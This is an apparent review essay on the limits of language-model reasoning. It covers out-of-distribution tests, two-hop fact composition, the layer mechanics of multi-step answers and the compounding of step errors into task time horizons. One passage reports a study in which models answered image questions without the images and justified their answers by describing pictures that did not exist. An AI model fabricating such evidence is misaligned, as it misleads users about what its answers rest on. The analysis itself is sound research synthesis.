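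The form of a model's written reasoning also affects how well it handles unfamiliar problems. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested models that plan routes around lakes on small maps, using maps unlike those in training. Models that wrote both coordinates and descriptions did substantially better on two difficult changes to the maps than models that wrote only one of these or no reasoning at all. All the models were given the same maps, so distance from the training data can't fully explain the errors.

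*Shape of Thought* (2025) found that familiarity affects fine-tuning. Models improved more on mathematics problems after training on solutions written by a stronger model, including solutions with wrong final answers, than after training on correct solutions written by people. The human solutions were further from what the models would have written themselves. On programming tasks, rewording human solutions made them much more useful for training. Correct machine-written solutions still worked better than wrong ones.

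### Altered versions of familiar tests

Most of the earlier evidence came from changing existing tasks. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues gave models familiar tasks with one assumption changed, such as addition in base 9, where 27 + 62 = 100. GPT-4 did much worse in base 9 than in base 10. Most people would also find base 9 harder, but the procedure is the same except that carrying happens at 9 instead of 10.

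In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned school mathematics problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Accuracy fell when only the numbers changed. It fell much further, by up to 65%, when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five. Every number in a schoolbook problem usually has a use, so a model that relies on the usual form of such problems would make this mistake.

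*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) examines how the probability of the answer, rather than the form of the question, affects accuracy. The effect is clearest in a cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, like DataAlchemy's F1. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were likely sequences of words and 13% when they were unlikely ones, although the procedure is the same. When the model's decoding of some letters is uncertain, its training on ordinary text makes it favour a common phrase. This helps with likely messages but causes errors in unlikely ones. GPT-4 was also far better at shifts of 13 places, which are popular online, than at other shifts that are no harder. In 2024 the same researchers found that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did much better overall but still showed a weaker version of the effect.

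These scores come from models that are now two or three years old, and reasoning models have since reduced such losses but not eliminated them. For instance, typos in exam questions lowered accuracy far less for GPT-5-thinking-nano than for Llama 3.1 8B.

Models can also score higher on a test when something in the prompt helps them recognise it. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models answered some questions about images correctly without receiving the images, and justified their answers by describing images that did not exist. Accuracy rose significantly when the prompt mentioned the benchmark's name. The researchers attribute this to models having learned the typical patterns of these datasets, and to some test questions having leaked into the training data. The name may also just tell the model what subject and style of answer to expect.

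Unusual wording by itself seems to matter less than vagueness or complicated clauses. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer six rewordings of each of 369,837 questions from 13 datasets. They sorted the questions into three levels of risk by how many of the six answers were wrong. Vague questions had 2.4 times the odds of being in a higher-risk group, and questions with complicated clauses had 1.8 times. The odds ratio was 1.1 for rare words and 1.0, meaning no difference, for specialised subjects.

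Rare words are at most a crude proxy for an unfamiliar task, because a question can use an uncommon word and still ask for something routine, such as adding kiwis instead of apples. The results are correlations, and some are hard to interpret. For example, questions with more clauses had lower odds of being risky, but questions labelled as having complex clauses had higher odds. Still, the results suggest that a user gains more from making a question precise than from avoiding unusual terms.

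### Easy questions that models sometimes fail

The altered tasks above measure average accuracy, which can hide cases where a model solves one version of a problem and fails the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures this directly with a benchmark of 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families of four closely related prompts that most people would find easy. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

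Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models in November 2026. The best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and they got every prompt in every family right at least once in four tries. But on average, they got every prompt right on all four tries in only 85.8% of families, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Weaker models were much less consistent, and one did this in only 18.6% of families.

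Part of this drop comes from requiring every answer in a family to be right. Each family has 16 answers, from four tries at each of four prompts. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get all 16 right in only about 61% of families. The top models did considerably better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families. They therefore have particular weaknesses as well as a low general rate of slips.

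It is less clear that those weaknesses are related to unfamiliarity. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and misreading a picture is a different problem from applying a familiar method to the wrong task. More reasoning also helped far less with visual questions than with text and symbols. The part of the benchmark closest to DataAlchemy, in which models must manipulate symbols strictly by rule, has only eight families of questions, and causal and counterfactual reasoning has only two. The strict score also doesn't separate two kinds of inconsistency. A model gets no credit for a family if it fails one version of a question every time, which would suggest dependence on form, but also if it fails one of four tries at the same prompt.

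The selection of questions also raises the error rates. Kelly and colleagues began with prompts that at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had answered incorrectly at least once in four tries. They also required that a failure look absurd. The results therefore show that leading models still fail some easy tasks, but not how common such failures are among easy tasks in general.

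### Proofs that were not in the training data

Kelly and colleagues contrast these failures with recent successes in mathematics. These include formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean 4, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs. A training corpus cannot contain the proof of an open problem, so these results must be new, but nobody can establish the same for an altered exam question.

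These results are incompatible with the strongest version of Zhao and colleagues' claim, that models only reproduce or slightly vary the reasoning they were trained on. They fit the theory of familiar steps much better, because each line of a formal proof applies a known rule or an earlier result, and the choice and order of the steps are new. DataAlchemy's models failed at new arrangements of just two operations, so they are a poor guide to what the strongest current systems can do.

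A successful proof is little evidence of how often a model makes errors, because a system can search through many attempts and keep only one that passes. If a single attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a valid proof, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 independent attempts is above 99%. The proof checker rejects the invalid attempts. Without it, someone would have to find a handful of valid proofs among thousands of plausible ones. Humanity's First Exam has the opposite rule, since one failure in 16 answers is enough to fail a family. A model can therefore do poorly on it even if it does very well when only one attempt has to succeed.

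Search and checking alone don't explain how a model solves unfamiliar problems. If a proof needs 100 steps and there are ten plausible choices at each, random search would have to look through 10<sup>100</sup> sequences. A checker can reject bad steps but doesn't propose good ones, so for search to succeed, the model has to give useful new steps a far higher probability than chance would, on a problem whose solution it has never seen.

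The mathematical results show that models can reason correctly about problems far from their training examples, but the altered tasks show that they do so less reliably than on familiar problems. This lower reliability matters most when nothing checks the output. For example, a user who asks an unusual tax question gets a single answer, and no program exists to reject it if it is wrong.

### Detecting unfamiliar input from inside the model

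If unfamiliar tasks cause reasoning errors, a signal of unfamiliarity inside the model might predict those errors. Image classification researchers have long built detectors for out-of-distribution inputs, and *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapts two of them to language models. The paper counts any incorrect answer as a hallucination, including reasoning errors.

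A model's internal activity just before it picks a token can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Each possible token has its own region of this space, and the most likely token is the one whose region contains the point. One detector measures how far the point is from the borders with other regions, because near a border a small change would have led to a different token. The other measures how well the point lines up with the direction that represents the most likely token. Liu and colleagues average the score over the whole answer and treat a low average as a warning.

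The table compares the border detector, at its best setting, with a standard measure based on the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. Each percentage is how often a wrong answer gets a worse score than a right one when one of each is picked at random, so 50% is chance.

| Model and measure | Common-sense questions | School mathematics | Algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, token probabilities | 63% | 70% | 73% |
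| Llama 3.2 3B, distance to borders | 69% | 76% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, token probabilities | 62% | 72% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, distance to borders | 72% | 77% | 78% |

The detector works better than the simple measure and barely slows the model down. Given a right answer and a wrong one, it would still rank the wrong one as safer about a quarter of the time.

Despite its origin, the method probably doesn't measure unfamiliarity. Its scores seem to reflect how close the model is to writing something else, which is a form of uncertainty. Liu and colleagues compute the score from the answer as the model writes it, and never compare the question with the training data. The original detectors need the average internal activity over the training set, which is impractical to calculate for a language model, so Liu and colleagues replaced it with the point at which the model has the least preference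 between tokens. When they used an average from the training questions of the common-sense test, the second detector's result fell from 66% to 63%. Those questions are only a stand-in for the text that the model learned from, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it gives no sign that using familiar data as a reference helps.

The tests also used well-known public benchmarks, without sorting the questions into familiar and unfamiliar ones. A better test would use a model with known training data, as in DataAlchemy, and check whether a signal recorded before the answer begins predicts which problems the model will get wrong. The spread of activity that Suresh and colleagues observed when they added typos to simple stories is closer to a signal of unfamiliar input, but they gave their small network only stories, with no problems to solve.

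A model could easily be confident on an unfamiliar task. If F2 always followed F1 in its training data, it may complete F1–F1 as if it were F1–F2, with high confidence at every token, and a detector that flags low confidence would miss the error.

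## Errors in combining facts and operations

The small models trained on DataAlchemy's letter puzzles had seen both operations and still failed on a new pairing of them. Large models can fail in a similar way with facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model has to identify the performer as John Lennon, then identify Lennon's spouse as Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but does not appear in the question. A model may correctly name the performer of *Imagine* and Lennon's spouse when asked separately, but get the combined question wrong.

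In 2022, Press and colleagues introduced a measure of this failure called the compositionality gap. It is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong among those whose two component questions it answers correctly. Wang, Yue and colleagues recount in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) that the gap was considerable in the models of the time and did not shrink as models grew. Larger models seemed to learn more facts without getting better at combining them.

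Small models still often fail to combine two facts that they can recall separately. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 pairs of linked facts. Together, the models answered 119 of 120 single-fact questions correctly, but each got only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions right in the first phrasing. They typically gave the intermediate answer instead of the final one, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

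Some of these errors can come from unreliable recall rather than a failure to combine facts. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that a model can answer a single question correctly once without being able to recall the fact reliably. Suppose a model recalls each of two facts on 80% of tries. It will often answer both single questions correctly, but even if it combines facts perfectly, it will get the two-hop question right only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). WikiProfile found many facts that frontier models recall when asked some questions but not others, so unreliable recall probably accounts for part of the measured gap.

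A model can also answer correctly without combining facts. Many documents that mention *Imagine* also mention Yoko Ono, so a model could link the song to her directly, without first identifying Lennon. Researchers call this a shortcut, and much of the work since 2022 has tried to rule it out.

### The order of lookups inside the network

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, each with its own weights. At every position in the text, the model holds a list of numbers, called a hidden representation, which each layer updates in turn. A model that answers without a chain of thought has to do both lookups, first finding "John Lennon" and then his spouse, in one pass through the layers. If it finds "John Lennon" only after passing the layers that could have supplied his spouse, it can no longer use them.

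Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this problem in six Llama and Pythia models, using 82,020 two-hop queries built from Wikidata. They dropped any query that a model could complete without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the relation ("The spouse of *Imagine* is"). They then copied hidden representations into a different prompt that leads the model to describe their contents, and checked whether the model named the bridge.

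The bridge was readable at the last token of the song title in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, usually in the early layers. The final answer tended to appear in later layers, at the last token of the query. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it failed despite having both facts. This delay fits the explanation well, but in two of the six models the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the failures than in the successes.

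A second experiment, called back-patching, tested the explanation more directly. For each failed query, Biran and colleagues recorded the hidden representation at a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue, so that layers it had already used ran again on the later representation. At least one choice of layers produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed queries, depending on the model and the token.

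The model's weights therefore often contain what it needs to finish the task, if it gets more layers to work with. But no one could obtain this success rate in practice, because the researchers counted a query as fixed if any pair of a later and an earlier layer worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some of the successes may be luck. Biran and colleagues regard back-patching as a method of analysis and expect a chain of thought to be far more effective.

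Other studies also find that the second lookup is the difficult one. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that larger models show stronger signs of the first lookup but perform about the same on the second. However, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the order of lookups across layers fully explains how models answer multi-hop questions.

### Facts learned in separate documents

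When a test uses real facts, the model may have read the combined answer somewhere. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) avoided this by fine-tuning models on facts about invented people. One training document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The model must then answer where Russ's spouse was born.

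They generated 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, to show the models what to do. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings. Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and could usually combine them in a chain of thought. When they had to answer directly, their accuracy on the 243 untaught combinations was no better than chance. The two open models also assigned the correct city about the same probability as a random one from the test.

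The result changed when the researchers changed where the facts came from.

| Source of the two facts | Direct answers to the combined question |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt among ten other chains | Above chance |
| One invented, one real | About 20% right |

Success with facts from the same document is weak evidence that a model combines them, because it may just learn to associate Russ with Showing. Mixing invented and real facts gives a better test. For instance, Llama 3 8B learned that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to name the creator of her favourite language. No document mentions the two people together, so the model can't beat chance by associating their names. Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts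 and about 65% of the real ones. If it had combined them perfectly, it would have answered about 64% of the combined questions correctly, but it managed only roughly a third of that.

Balesni and colleagues also tested whether the model failed because it stored the facts in the wrong order across its layers. If it stored facts in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%, but it was at chance. They then forced the order by training the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones. The model still couldn't combine them, but this training also weakened its recall of the single facts, so the result is inconclusive. They also trained the model to represent the bridge internally, but it learned to do this only for the training questions, not for new ones.

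Balesni and colleagues' explanation is that a bridge entity has two roles. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns whom Russ married, and to respond to "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. The internal form that works for producing a name may be useless for looking something up. Real names such as Scala have appeared in both roles many times, which might be why the mixed case works, but Balesni and colleagues do not explain that case.

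*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* describes a remedy that fits this explanation. If training includes simple exercises that map each bridge entity to itself, models can combine facts without seeing examples of facts being combined, at least in a simplified dataset. The problem also seems to extend beyond fine-tuning. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tested models on questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" about people in a set of 100,000. In most settings, the models rarely succeeded for people held out from the combined training examples, even when they could name the friend and give the friend's birthday.

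### Why comparing facts is easier than chaining them

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 20 random facts about each of 2,000 entities. In the training data, 95% of the facts appeared both alone and as part of two-hop combinations, while the other 5% appeared only alone.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned over 99% of its training data but got at most 9.2% of new combinations of the familiar facts right. After around 50 times as many steps, its accuracy on those new combinations was almost perfect. This kind of improvement, long after a model has fitted its training data, is called grokking. But accuracy stayed at zero on combinations of facts that had appeared only alone in training, even after 2 million steps.

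By contrast, when the task was to compare two facts, such as the ages of two people, the model could, after long training, also compare people whose ages had appeared only as single facts.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues replaced individual hidden representations and recorded which replacements changed the answer. In the chaining task, the lower layers looked up the bridge and the upper layers looked up the second fact. A fact therefore had to be stored in the lower layers for use as a first hop and again in the upper layers for use as a second. Storing the upper copy helps during training only if the fact appears as a second hop in some training example. In the comparison task, the lower layers looked up both ages in parallel and the upper layers compared them, so one copy of each fact was enough.

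If this explanation is right, sharing weights between layers should help, because a fact stored once would then be available at every layer. Wang and colleagues found that a version of weight sharing improved chaining for facts that had appeared in training only on their own. They also found that grokking happened much faster when the training data had more combinations per single fact, but not when there was more data in the same mix. With 18 combinations for each single fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. If large models learn in the same way, long-tail facts should be especially hard to use as the second step in a chain, since few documents build on them.

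Balesni and colleagues deliberately put the second facts in higher layers, and their model still failed, so the missing upper copy can't be the whole explanation. A model may need both a copy of the fact in the higher layers and a bridge in a form that those layers can use.

### Multiplication as a graph of small steps

Arithmetic requires a model to combine operations instead of facts. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represents such tasks as computation graphs, in which each node is an intermediate value and arrows connect it to the values used to calculate it. For 7 × 49, the graph includes 7 × 9 = 63 (write 3, carry 6), 7 × 4 = 28, 28 + 6 = 34, and the final 343. Longer numbers produce deeper and wider graphs. The paper also uses graphs for a problem about choosing numbers from a list and for logic puzzles, where each node is a partly filled grid of houses and owners.

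In 2023, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right without extra training. GPT-3, after fine-tuning on about 1.8 million multiplications, became almost perfect on new products of the sizes in its training data, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training on fully written-out steps didn't help it generalise to larger problems, and neither did training for much longer in the hope that it would eventually generalise (known as grokking). The longer training cost $50,000 for the version without written steps.

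Dziri and colleagues checked how often the entire calculation leading to each intermediate value had appeared in the model's training data. Calculations behind right answers had appeared significantly more often than those behind wrong ones. The researchers concluded that the model was matching parts of calculations it had seen, not applying a general method. But this is a correlation, and calculations that recur often, such as those with zeros and ones, may also be easier.

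Correct answers with errors in their written steps are better evidence. When the model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size not in the training data, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one such error. The model can't have obtained those answers by following the steps it wrote. It can get some digits without the full method. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so any number ending in 7 times any number ending in 9 ends in 3.

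Some models are less limited than GPT-3 was on larger products. The Qwen3-4B model in Liang and colleagues' study reused familiar operations in new chains far more successfully. Performance still depends on the chain lengths practised in training, however. *Composition Collapse* reports that training on chains of one depth removed most of the remaining failures at that depth but helped only weakly at neighbouring depths.

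### What the impossibility proofs cover

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single attention layer can't reliably combine two long lists of facts in its prompt. In attention, each position in a text collects information from the others as weighted averages. Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of *n* people, then the professions of *n* women, and asks for the profession of John's mother. The layer collects everything at once, before it has identified John's mother as Helen, so it can't select Helen's profession and has to carry information about all the professions.

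The amount it can carry is limited. With *H* attention heads (units that each compute a separate average), *d* numbers per head and *p* bits per number, at most *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits about the professions reach the position that has to give the answer. A full description of an arbitrary list, with *n* possible values for each entry, takes *n* log₂ *n* bits. The layer must therefore make errors whenever

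*n* log₂ *n* > *H*(*d* + 1)*p*.

If the list exceeds the layer's information limit, at least two different lists produce the same information, so the layer gives the same answer for both, even about a woman whose profession differs between them. With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the limit is 66,048 bits, which a list of about 5,300 people reaches. For 10,000 people with randomly assigned professions, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 17%. This guaranteed minimum never exceeds a third, however long the list is.

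The theorem explains little about the errors of current models, which have dozens of layers. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't hold for more than one layer. They also note that the same reasoning applies to looking up a single fact in a long list, if the answer has to appear at the last token, so the limit isn't specific to combining facts. The theorem is also about facts in the prompt, and Balesni and colleagues found that models can combine those.

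For models with many layers, Peng and colleagues use a different argument. One pass through a fixed number of layers needs working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that some problems need more, such as deciding whether any sequence of permitted steps leads from a starting point to a goal. If that belief is correct, no transformer can solve every large case of this problem in one pass, but the theorem doesn't establish how large the case must be. The argument also doesn't explain the multiplication errors. Dziri and colleagues state that a transformer with the right weights can in principle perform all the tasks they tested, so GPT-3 failed at larger products because of what it had learned.

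### What writing out the intermediate step fixes

Once a model has written "The performer of *Imagine* is John Lennon", the bridge is part of the text. The model then processes it from the first layer, so every layer is available for the second lookup, and the name is in the same form as in the documents from which the model learned about Lennon. This solves the problem whether the cause is a missing copy of the second fact in the upper layers or a bridge in the wrong internal form. This is probably why Balesni and colleagues' models could combine invented facts with a chain of thought but failed completely without one.

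Writing out steps can't supply a fact that the model lacks, and the model still has to find the right steps. A question about "the spouse of the performer" states its steps, but many problems don't. Wang and colleagues built a task in which a model had to compare the ages of two people without being told either age. It first had to find two other people who linked them, among an average of 28,200 facts. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right about 33% of the time. With all the facts in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 28.7% right when answering directly and 11.3% with a chain of thought. In 70.7% of its chains, it searched for a while and then concluded that the question had no definite answer. A small transformer trained on the same facts until it grokked got 99.3% right.

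Gemini 1.5 Pro is a 2024 model, and reasoning models have since become much better at search, as their mathematical proofs show. But the experiment separates finding the intermediate step from using it, two abilities that two-hop questions test together. Writing steps down mainly helps a model use them. The written steps may also contain mistakes, and in Dziri and colleagues' graphs, models produced wrong values more often by applying correct operations to wrong inputs than by applying wrong operations.

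### How many hops current models manage without writing

The early finding that larger models are no better at combining facts no longer holds for real facts learned in pre-training. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the facts in 80% of cases when the intermediate answer was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year, as in a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A single figure for the compositionality gap can therefore hide large differences between kinds of facts.

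In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models from scratch on chains of two, three and four hops. The amount of training data needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers needed grew in proportion to the number of hops. Even two hops take a lot of training. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), every model answered at least 99% of single-hop questions about birth years, but only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, reached about 50% on the two-hop version. Adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of the models' advantage over guessing.

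The strongest commercial models do much better than this. On questions designed to prevent shortcuts, GPT-4 answered about 10% of two-hop questions correctly without visible reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions. Adding meaningless filler (the numbers from 1 to 300) after the question raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to that 60%. Filler gives a model more positions at which to compute but no extra layers, so a shortage of layers can't have been the only obstacle.

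In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff used 43 benchmarks to estimate how long people need for tasks that a model gets right half the time without a chain of thought. The estimate was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and the figure for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. The direction of this trend agrees with the two-hop results, although human time doesn't measure the number of hops and some of the benchmarks test factual recall.

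GPT-6 Astra has gone further, and can answer some questions with four or five hops directly. It reportedly sends its hidden representations through some of the same layers more than once, which resembles both back-patching and the weight sharing that Wang and colleagues recommended, although OpenAI doesn't credit this design for the improvement. Astra's accuracy still falls as hops are added. To answer one question, it has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. It was right in all 20 attempts. Its accuracy fell to 70% when the question described Belgrade by its position on the Danube instead of naming it, and to 20% when Astra also had to work out the river from Albert Einstein's birthplace.

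## How small error rates add up over many steps

Writing out intermediate steps helps a model combine facts and operations, but every step it writes is another chance to make a mistake. In the simplest model of how these chances add up, each step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. Nothing corrects an error, so one wrong step ruins the task. Two steps then succeed with probability p × p, and t steps with probability p<sup>t</sup>. Setting this equal to a success rate s and taking logarithms gives the horizon length:

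horizon = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Chance that 100 steps are all right | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, used this argument in 2023 against models that write one token at a time. If every token has some fixed chance of introducing an error the model can't recover from, the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with its length. For a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens to be right half the time, the chance of such an error could be at most about 0.007% per token. Yet reasoning models often get the right answer after chains that long, so either very few tokens introduce unrecoverable errors, or the models recover from many of their mistakes.

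The same formula implies that a small gain in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a score on single steps, but it multiplies the horizon by about ten. Step accuracies of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98% give 50% horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, so each doubling takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the last. Progress on short tests can therefore seem to slow down while the horizon grows exponentially.

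Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration. In their experiment, step accuracy fell as the task went on, partly through self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its earlier mistakes are in the context.

### Steps that get harder in longer tasks

If steps differ in difficulty, their average accuracy isn't enough to predict how often a task succeeds. A task with 98 perfect steps and two that fail half the time has an average step accuracy of 99%, but it succeeds only 25% of the time. It would succeed 37% of the time if all 100 steps were 99% accurate. Success on such tasks depends mostly on whether they include the hard steps.

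*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for such weak points in seven tasks, including multiplication, counting objects and two programming problems. Each task could be made longer without requiring any new skill. For each one, the researchers sorted the errors of small open models into about five to ten types, such as recalling the wrong item, updating a running state incorrectly or splitting a number into the wrong digits. One or two types accounted for most of the errors. In a puzzle that required tracking a state through 50 actions, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling the wrong name.

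As three of these tasks got longer, Qwen2.5-7B made many more errors of the main types, while the share of problems with other errors changed little. The simple model, with a constant error rate for each type, predicts that every type should become more common as steps are added. However, the researchers focused on the first error in each solution, so an early error of a main type could hide later errors of other types.

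The researchers traced these errors partly to a few attention heads that strengthen the wrong continuation and suppress the right one. Switching off a single head often restored the right token. They built a program that chooses a head to switch off when the model is unusually uncertain. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on the seven tasks by 6.8 points. When they told the program exactly where the errors were, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 61.3%. So in many of these failures, the network had computed much of what it needed for the right answer.

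In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) tested more directly whether the same step is harder in a longer task. Each problem gives a starting number and two lists. At every step, the model multiplies the current number by the next entry in the first list and adds the next entry in the second. The 24-step version of each problem is the first half of the 48-step version, so a model with constant accuracy per step should get the first 24 results right equally often in both.

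Qwen3-8B, with thinking on, got all the steps shared by the short and long versions of the task right in 697 of 800 short runs and 573 of 800 long runs. In a second experiment with different sampling settings, among runs with no errors before step 19, it made an error in steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of runs when the task ended at step 24 and in 13.4% when the task continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, a model from another developer, doubling the task from 48 to 96 steps lowered success on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points. Some of the longer runs gave no readable answer, but even if all of these had been right on the first 48 steps, the drop would have been at least 22.8 points.

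Longer lists lowered accuracy more than longer answers did. In a third experiment, again with Qwen3-8B, doubling the length of the lists while asking for only 24 results lowered accuracy by 11.5 points. Asking for all 48 results from those lists lowered it by a further 1.3 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. For gpt-oss-20b, the two drops were 16.9 and 11.4 points. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen's prompt, far fewer than there are in the documents researchers usually use to study problems with long inputs. Self-conditioning can't easily explain the drop, because Zhao counted only the steps before the first wrong result.

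The wrong names in the 50-action puzzle and the effect of longer lists both suggest that models have more trouble finding the right item when there are more candidates. But Qwen3-8B also wrote 1.42 times as many tokens when the lists were longer, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the harder search from that of the longer reasoning. When Qwen received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, with the correct starting value and only the remaining entries, it did about as well as on the first 24 steps of a short task.

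### Half-lives and time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures horizons in human working time instead of steps. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time human experts typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. This time indicates how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

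Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. This is the p<sup>t</sup> model with minutes in place of steps, and the 50% horizon becomes a half-life, as in radioactive decay. A model that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 0.32 times its 50% horizon (ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5)). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. By eye, the constant rate fitted the six models about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. It fitted people less well. They succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half, so a constant rate predicts about 0.4% at 12 hours,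 but they still succeeded on more than 20%.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* cites a new analysis that fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve:

success rate = exp(−(t ÷ c)<sup>k</sup>)

Here t is the task's length in human time and c sets the overall scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimated k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people.

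The choice of curve matters most for users who need high reliability. For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes, while a curve with k at 0.6 implies about 2 minutes. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the curve with k at 0.6 and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, but we can't tell from the data which is right.

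A k below 1 also does not show that a model becomes more reliable as it works. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half carry a 10% risk. In the first minute, 5.5% of attempts fail. After 30 minutes, most attempts at the riskier tasks have failed, so the average risk among the remaining attempts is about 1.5% per minute, even though no task has become safer.

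METR's tasks do seem to differ this much. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would all succeed or all fail on only about 3% of the tasks.

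Zhao proves that when a model's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, METR's curve is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. Repeated attempts at the same tasks, which are more informative, show no sign of a falling rate in METR's data and suggest a rising one for several leading models. But that conclusion holds only if a long task starts out like a short one, which was not true in the experiments with lists.

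Equal amounts of human time don't carry an equal risk of failure either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that outside this range difficulty rises steadily with human time. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

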